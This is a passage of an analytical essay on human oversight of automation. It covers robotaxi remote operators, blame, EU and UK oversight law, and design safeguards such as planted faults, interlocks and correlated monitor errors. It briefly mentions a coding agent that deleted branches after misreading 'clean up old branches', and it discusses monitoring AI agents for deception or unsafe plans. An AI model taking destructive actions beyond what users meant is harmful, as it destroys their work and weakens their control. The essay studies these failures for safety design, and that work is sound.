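Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That is consistent with Waymo's explanation that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not adapted them to a larger one. The company responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would ask less often. This reduces the load on the agents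 but also removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars are good at judging dark junctions by themselves.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had set up a system for prioritising problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to vehicles was, or when it would have more capacity.

### When the remote operator is wrong

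Remote staff can also make a correct system do the wrong thing. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

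The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images because of a slow connection. Both seem unlikely because the agent was in Michigan. The agents who need only a local licence are the half of Waymo's agents who work abroad, and Waymo's usual one-way delay within the United States is 150 milliseconds. The office's stronger point is that every company assured it that a car would ignore dangerous advice, which this car did not do.

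Waymo's school bus violations cannot all be attributed to its remote staff, since only the 12 January case has a published account of a remote agent's error. The Austin school district counted 19 violations in the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the company's software fix had worked. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

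Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), and the company has reported three crashes while they were doing so:

| Crash | Why the remote operator took over | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | Car would not move forward | Metal fence, at 8 mph |
| Austin, January 2026 | Safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | Construction barricade, at 9 mph |
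| Houston, 2026 | Car had stopped on a dead-end street | Tree stump, at 2 mph |

Electrek (2026) describes the two Austin crashes, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes the one in Houston. All three happened at low speed, and they don't show that remote driving is more dangerous than the alternatives. Remote operators take over when the car is already stuck, so they get the difficult cases, and Tesla has not said how many they handled without a crash. But these operators had to make sense of an unfamiliar street through delayed camera video. At some companies, the delay from car to operator averages as much as 300 milliseconds. With that delay, a car moving at 10 mph would be 1.3 metres ahead of where its operator saw it. Tesla did not give Markey's office a figure for its own delay, and no US federal standard sets a limit.

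Waymo says its staff have never driven a car remotely on US roads. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but have done so only in training. Not driving cars remotely avoids the risk of doing so, but someone then has to travel to any car that staff cannot get moving with advice, as happened 63 times during the power cut.

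Companies may nevertheless turn to remote staff when their software falls short. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they could drive into construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA, the remedy included better software and more remote assistance for cars that had entered such a zone. Rivers reports another 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. These incidents don't show that the remote staff performed badly, because helping a car out of a closed lane is a different task from keeping it out.

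### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where the operators had misleading information but early accounts focused on their mistakes.

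Rasmussen's work helps explain why operators so often get the blame. Like Hollnagel, he observed that people routinely depart from written rules, so after an accident investigators can nearly always find somebody who broke one. They usually find the operator first because the operator's actions were closest in time to the accident. The people who cut the staffing or removed a safeguard may have done so years earlier without breaking any rule.

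After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her case fits Elish's description only in part. Uber had weakened the safeguards around her, but an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

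It is reasonable to blame an operator for failing to do what a trained and attentive operator could have done with the same information and in the same time. If a car swerves into another vehicle before anyone could react, blaming the person behind the wheel would create a moral crumple zone. The Austin school bus case is less clear. The agent answered a simple question wrongly, but Waymo decided how much the agent could see and how much weight the car would give to a single "No".

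Misplaced blame also weakens the incentive to fix the system. Suppose a company's machines cause accidents that do an average of $2.5 million in damage a year, and a safeguard costing $1 million a year would prevent them. A company that had to pay for all the damage would buy the safeguard. If operators and victims bear 80% of the loss, the accidents cost the company only $500,000 a year, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

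### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI for recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 14* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

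Article 14 also lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The European Commission publishes the wording, which in substance covers these abilities:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
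- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

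None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The previous date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. Cars are largely outside these provisions because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules.

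The list corresponds quite closely to the steps of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, but it is much less specific about how well the overseer must perform them. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors to catch, no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many systems one person may supervise. A company could give someone a stop button and a day's training, then assign them so many cases that they have seconds for each. Whether that counts as "effective" oversight will depend on technical standards, regulators and courts. The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, since Skitka and her colleagues found that training people about the bias did not stop them from missing problems the machine had failed to flag.

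McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how companies should put a human in the loop or who that person is. The second complaint is overstated, because the EU AI Act requires the deployer to choose someone with the right competence and authority. But the choice could create a moral crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for failures they had little control over. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A provider might therefore write instructions that no busy person could follow completely, then cite them if harm occurs.

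### The British rule for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties responsibility for driving to whether a person has to watch the road. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without someone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, or "user-in-charge", is not guilty of any offence arising from the way it drives. Instead, a company answers to the regulator for the driving. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as having insurance. A separate 2018 law requires the insurer to compensate people the car injures while driving itself.

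The car may signal the user-in-charge to take over, but it must give them enough time to do so. When that time runs out, they become responsible for the driving again, even if they have not touched the wheel. They must therefore stay awake and fit to drive. The car must also be able to cope safely if they don't respond. This condition is sensible because some participants in the takeover experiments never reacted.

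The EU requires a capable overseer, while Britain lifts blame from the person overseeing a car only once the car no longer relies on them. The British rule prevents a company from advertising a car as self-driving and then holding the customer to a driver's duties. But it does not protect operators who have to monitor a car, including those who test unfinished systems, as in Tempe. They are still legally drivers, although their task may be harder than ordinary driving. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

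### Do oversight rules make systems safer?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on the human oversight of government algorithms and concluded, from the evidence on how people perform, that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. The rules then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection to an algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision. They also let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff.

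Suppose an algorithm for welfare claims is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and reviewers catch 20 of those errors without adding any. The remaining error rate is 8%. If the public would accept no more than 1%, reviewers would have to catch 90 of the 100. A government that approves the algorithm because people review its decisions has in effect accepted an 8% error rate, probably without knowing it. Without the promise of review, it might have rejected the algorithm.

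*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that organisations can keep formal human oversight while losing the ability to question a machine's recommendations. Reviewers may lack the time, evidence or authority to do so. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules address some of those deficiencies. A legal duty to give overseers authority makes it harder to punish someone for stopping a system. A duty to train them protects a budget that managers would otherwise be tempted to cut, and in Rasmussen's terms it limits how far cost pressure can push the work. Records let an investigator find out whether a reviewer had four minutes or four seconds for a case. Without such duties, the robotaxi companies were able to refuse to tell a US senator how often their staff intervene.

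This is a good case for requiring authority, training and records, but it does not show that a reviewer will catch enough errors to make a bad system acceptable. Green's proposal is compatible with much of it. He would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before the system is used. This would be slow and expensive, and a small agency might struggle to produce the evidence. For the welfare algorithm, however, a trial on a few hundred cases with known answers could reveal that reviewers were missing four errors in five.

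## Design measures that make intervention succeed or unnecessary

An agency whose reviewers miss four errors in five has two options besides accepting the errors or abandoning the system. It can make it easier for reviewers to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do or act, or it can change the system so that fewer failures need a person to catch them.

### Planted failures

Operators miss rare faults partly because they hardly ever see one, so an employer can plant artificial ones. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn at once whether they caught the planted item, and the employer gets a record of each screener's performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that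 many countries require it.

Signal detection theory suggests why this might work. In the earlier example of 100 faults among 100,000 outputs, an operator trying to minimize errors caught only 6% of the faults. If the employer plants another 2,000 faults that are equally hard to spot, the criterion that minimizes errors becomes less strict. The operator then catches 38% of both real and planted faults, but also raises about 260 false alarms.

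*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found a smaller benefit and a different mechanism. Students searched displays of letters for rare targets. In the eye-tracking experiment, 32 people found 75.6% of the real targets when researchers mixed in extra displays with known targets, and 68.0% without the extra displays. False alarms did not increase significantly. Participants examined no more of each display, but they looked sooner at shapes resembling the known targets.

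When participants had to look for both a T and an O, but every planted target was the same letter, they became no better at finding the other letter. An employer that plants only familiar failures may therefore train its operators to find only those. The extra displays also made the task 20% to 33% longer. At airports, visible flaws can make the projected images look unrealistic, so screeners may partly be learning to recognise the projection.

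Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the output of AI agents and treating missed ones as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of supporting them. The planted errors also have to be harmless if someone approves them. In Anthropic's test, for example, the dangerous command never ran.

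### Monitoring the driver's attention

Carmakers can check continuously whether a driver is paying attention, but drivers adapt to whatever the car measures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund, ran two studies of this with MIT researchers, each a month long. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), they drove more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

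That looks like good performance if the aim is a quick response to warnings. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many of these drivers soon learned the timing of the reminders, so they could do something else in between and nudge the wheel when necessary. In the other study, 29 people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were distracted more than 30% of the time.

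These results show that a hand on the wheel is a poor measure of attention, though the drivers might have been even less attentive without the warnings. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to trick than a sensor that detects a nudge of the wheel, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Someone also has to act on what the camera records, which Uber seldom did.

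### Showing what the machine will do next

Automation would surprise operators less often if they could see what it was about to do. Boeing's navigation displays, for example, draw an arc on the map where the aircraft will reach the altitude the pilot has selected. A pilot who has entered the wrong rate of descent can see that the arc is in the wrong place before the aircraft gets there. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed its autopilot panel to show vertical speed as a four-digit number, so that 3,300 feet per minute no longer looked like 3.3 degrees.

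A coding agent can offer a similar preview. If the agent that misunderstood "clean up old branches" had first listed the branches it was about to delete and the server they were on, the user could have compared the list with what they meant. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, which makes it easier to see how they relate. This works only if the agent can prepare the changes without applying them.

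A preview is only as accurate as the data behind it. On Air France Flight 447, the bars on the pilots' display were easy to read but wrong. Displays can also create work. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a study by Cook and Woods of anaesthetists with new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, the staff had to complete an elaborate set-up to get a screen on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call it the "normal" screen, although the machine never showed it by default.

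### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's answer first may start from it rather than the evidence. An employer can require them to record their own judgement before they see it, but in the heart-sound experiment this did not make physicians more accurate.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's may still help the organisation, even if it doesn't help the individual. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) points out that the usual assumption that human and machine are independent describes an idealised case in which neither has access to the other's output. A hospital that keeps physicians' first answers has an independent record to compare with the AI's, so it can notice a failing AI even if individual physicians do not. However, people have to do the whole task every time, so the AI saves them less work. Mitchell and colleagues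 also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

Another option is to show people the machine's evidence but not its conclusion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people who received search results without the model's verdict relied on AI more appropriately.

Telling people where an answer came from is even easier. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms on which either an AI or another radiologist had already marked suspicious areas. The reviewers knew who had made the marks in half of the readings. They corrected an error in 19.1% of those readings, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. Labeling the report about the Chinese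 ship in this way would have taken almost no effort.

### Giving the operator more time

An operator who cannot act faster may still succeed if the harm takes longer to become permanent. If deleted files go to a holding area for 30 days, the operator has a month instead of seconds to notice a mistaken deletion and restore them. The organisation has to pay for the storage and keep data it may have wanted to destroy. The method does not help with actions that cannot be reversed, such as an agent publishing a secret.

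A delay helps when it comes before a harmful action and the operator knows about it. Uber's one-second braking delay failed on both counts.

Exchanges pause trading to interrupt sudden falls in price. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a widely used stock-index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. Buyers might have returned anyway, so the recovery is weak evidence that the pause worked. Pauses can also do harm if traders rush to sell before one begins. China introduced market-wide pauses in January 2016 and suspended their use after four trading days, two of which had ended early because the safeguard closed the market.

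Halts based on market prices are also a poor defence against a single company's faulty software. Knight Capital needed a limit on its own losses. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so an automatic cut-off at $20 million would have stopped the trading after about two minutes, before anyone understood the fault.

Stopping is a good default only if the system is safe when stopped. Railway air brakes stop a train when they lose air pressure. Waymo's cars also stopped when their software was uncertain during the San Francisco power cut, but a stationary car in the road can delay an ambulance. Where stopping is dangerous, engineers can design a system to stay safe for a while without help, as nuclear plants do during what is called a grace period.

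### Removing the need for a rescue

Dulac and colleagues rank backups and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and they prefer to eliminate the hazard. One of their simplest examples is a pair of connectors that will not fit together if a technician tries to join the wrong wires, so the technician doesn't have to notice the mistake.

An interlock does the same for an action that is dangerous only in some circumstances. It might prevent a ferry from leaving port with its bow doors open. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software in place of the hardware interlocks used in earlier models, and it gave six patients massive overdoses. The earlier Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but its interlocks cut off the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. This comparison is unusually good evidence for interlocks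 because the two machines shared a fault but differed in their protection.

When engineers can't prevent a wrong action, they can limit its size. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed its MCAS flight-control software to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once each time the angle became too high. It also limited how far the software could move the stabilizer, so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots no longer have to recognise a runaway stabilizer within seconds to survive a false sensor reading.

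Companies can limit AI agents in similar ways. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying which actions an agent may take without approval and having software check whatever doesn't require human judgement. In the invented database failure, the company could also have loosened the coupling by allowing only one agent at a time to change the database. The other agents would have had to wait and then check whether their changes still made sense.

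All these measures reduce performance somewhat. An agent that has to wait responds more slowly to a real emergency, and an interlock may block an unusual but necessary action. If a ship were on fire at the dock, for example, its captain might need to leave with the doors open. Designers can add an override, but crews may then start using it when there is no emergency.

### A second automatic monitor

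A company that can't remove a hazard may add a second monitor to catch what the operator misses. Let $p_h$ be the chance that the operator misses a fault and $p_a$ the chance that the automatic monitor misses it. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho$ (rho), the chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_h p_a + \rho\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)\,p_a(1-p_a)}$$

Suppose the operator misses 20% of faults and the monitor 10%. If their misses are independent, $\rho$ is zero and both miss only 2%. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure is

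$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.3\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.02 + 0.036 = 0.056$$

or 5.6%, nearly three times as many. At a correlation of about 0.67, both miss 10%. The operator then misses every fault that the monitor misses and adds nothing to it.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the case of independent errors to defend imperfect AI. A test of laboratory safety had judged AI models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that such a model can still be valuable as a second check, because it doesn't get tired and its errors differ from a person's. The paper multiplies the two miss rates to estimate the benefit. The last column here repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.4:

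| Hazards the person catches | Hazards the AI catches | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| 80% | 70% | 6% | 13% |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 70% | 15% | 24% |

The AI helps in every row, and it helps the tired worker a great deal, so Radpour is right that an AI can be useful without reaching 70%. But in the second row it reduces missed hazards from 20% to 13%, not to 6%, which is about half the promised benefit.

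The calculation also assumes that people remain as careful as before. With a correlation of 0.4, the benefit in the second row would disappear if the person's own miss rate rose from 20% to about 37%. Radpour calls uncritical reliance on AI the most dangerous situation, but argues that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises. The paper measures no correlations to support the latter claim.

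The flying experiment by Skitka and her colleagues suggests that a computer aid may not reduce the number of events people miss. People without the aid missed 3% of events, while people with it missed 41% of the events it failed to point out. At that rate, if an aid failed to point out 10% of events, people using it would miss at least 4.1% of all events, more than people working alone. The aid would have to overlook fewer than about 7% of events to be an improvement.

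### How correlated the errors are

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. They compared the majority answers of small groups of raters with those of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. People are therefore a better check on an AI model than a second model is, but they still tend to make many of the same errors. The researchers chose tasks that models found difficult, and the raters were not experts, so the correlation between people's and models' errors may be different for other tasks or expert raters.

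The errors of two AI systems can be just as correlated in practical work. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes two AI agents that sorted cases by urgency. More than half of the system's errors occurred when the agents agreed, so a supervisor who reviewed only disagreements would have missed them. Checking every part of a machine by the same process causes a similar problem. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

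The mammogram study by Sossavi and colleagues allows a similar calculation for radiologists. In 368 readings of breasts with cancer, the first reader missed 52, the second missed 45, and both missed 32. If the misses had been independent, they would have had about six misses in common.

| Pair | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and Claude Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | 22% | 13% | About 0.4 |
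| Two AI agents (*Harnessing Disagreement*) | 13.4% | 3.8% | 0.61 |
| First and second readers of mammograms (Sossavi and colleagues) | 8.7% | 1.7% | 0.61 |

The figure in the last row is approximate because it combines AI and human first readers, and because several radiologists read the same cancers. Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, so readers tend to miss the same ones even if neither influences the other. In this study, though, the second reader could also see the first reader's marks.

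Errors seem to coincide less when the readers work separately. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had overlooked in routine screening. The models found 83% and 80% of them, moderately less than the 90% and 87% they found of the cancers that screening had detected. This supports Radpour's argument in cases where the AI gives a separate opinion.

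AI assistance can make people more likely to err on the same questions as the AI. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, the raters were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. The researchers didn't establish that they had assigned raters at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

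An AI monitor can improve results even if the people using it stop finding anything it misses. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers examined images from a swallowed camera. With AI, they found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions, up from 86.4% without it, but they recorded no lesion that the AI had not flagged. If the AI began to miss some kind of lesion, these results give little reason to expect the readers to catch it.

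Hospitals may find it hard to measure the correlation in their own records, because nobody notices a fault that both the person and the monitor miss. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports that at least one of three AI programs detected eight brain bleeds that two radiologists had missed. But 3,517 of the 3,902 scans received no further review, because both radiologists and all three programs had judged them clear. Any bleed that all five missed is therefore absent from the results. Planted faults avoid this problem because the employer knows where they are.

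A second monitor also adds false alarms. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI programs wrongly flagged 12.65% of the scans without a brain bleed, while radiologists who could see the AI's results wrongly flagged 0.17%. The formula counts a fault as caught if either the person or the monitor raises an alarm, so it is right only if someone investigates every alarm.

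### Whether safeguards add too much complexity

Perrow warned that each new safeguard can fail or interact with the rest. This is a strong objection to backups and monitors, especially in software. According to Dulac and colleagues, the programs that manage backup systems are often so complicated that they cause failures themselves. Backups also don't help when every part works as designed but the design is wrong. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a false signal as they unfolded during descent. The software, working as designed, interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air, and a second copy of the software would have done the same.

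The objection is weaker against measures that remove options. A connector that fits only one socket adds no part that can fail, and a limit on an agent's access reduces the number of systems it can disrupt. An interlock does add a part, but engineers can often keep it simple and separate from the software it guards, as they did on the Therac-20.

When two safeguards interact, it can be hard to decide whether to keep both. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking in its test car, which made the car simpler but removed a safeguard that would probably have helped in the Tempe crash. Uber later kept both its own system and Volvo's on. Added complexity is therefore a reason to test how a safeguard interacts with the rest of the system, but it isn't enough to justify leaving the safeguard out.

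### Hollnagel and Dekker's objection

Hollnagel and Dekker argue more broadly that the standard remedies for human error, which are training, procedures, design and automation, can all make the problem worse. Each is meant to make people's work more uniform, on the assumption that it varies too much. That makes it harder for operators to adapt when the plan doesn't fit the situation, and may leave them with more gaps to fill.

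An automated system's program accepts only the inputs its designers anticipated. The designer therefore has to assume that the operator will interpret each display correctly and choose from a fixed set of responses, in effect treating the operator as another machine. An operator who sees something the designers did not expect may have no way to enter that information.

Some evidence supports individual remedies, but in two cases people adapted to the remedy instead of the danger it was meant to address. The Tesla drivers learned to give the response the car required without paying the attention that response was supposed to indicate. The students who practised on one planted letter got no better at finding the other.

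However, *The ironies of 'human factors'* is a theoretical paper and doesn't measure how often these remedies backfire. One of its main examples is the 737 MAX, whose pilots lacked training on MCAS. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that such training could have extended the pilots' abilities, so they object only to training that narrows what people can do. They also want managers to understand why people do their work as they do, and to keep variation in how they do it within acceptable limits.

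That aim is compatible with many of the measures above. Reversible actions let operators experiment more freely because they can undo mistakes, and limits on MCAS leave pilots in control of the aircraft. The objection applies more strongly to measures that demand a particular response at a particular moment, such as nudging a wheel or clicking "approve". Hollnagel and Dekker suggest that designers learn how a measure affects daily work by asking operators questions such as "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do?" Designers could have asked the anaesthetists this before the next version of their monitor went on sale.
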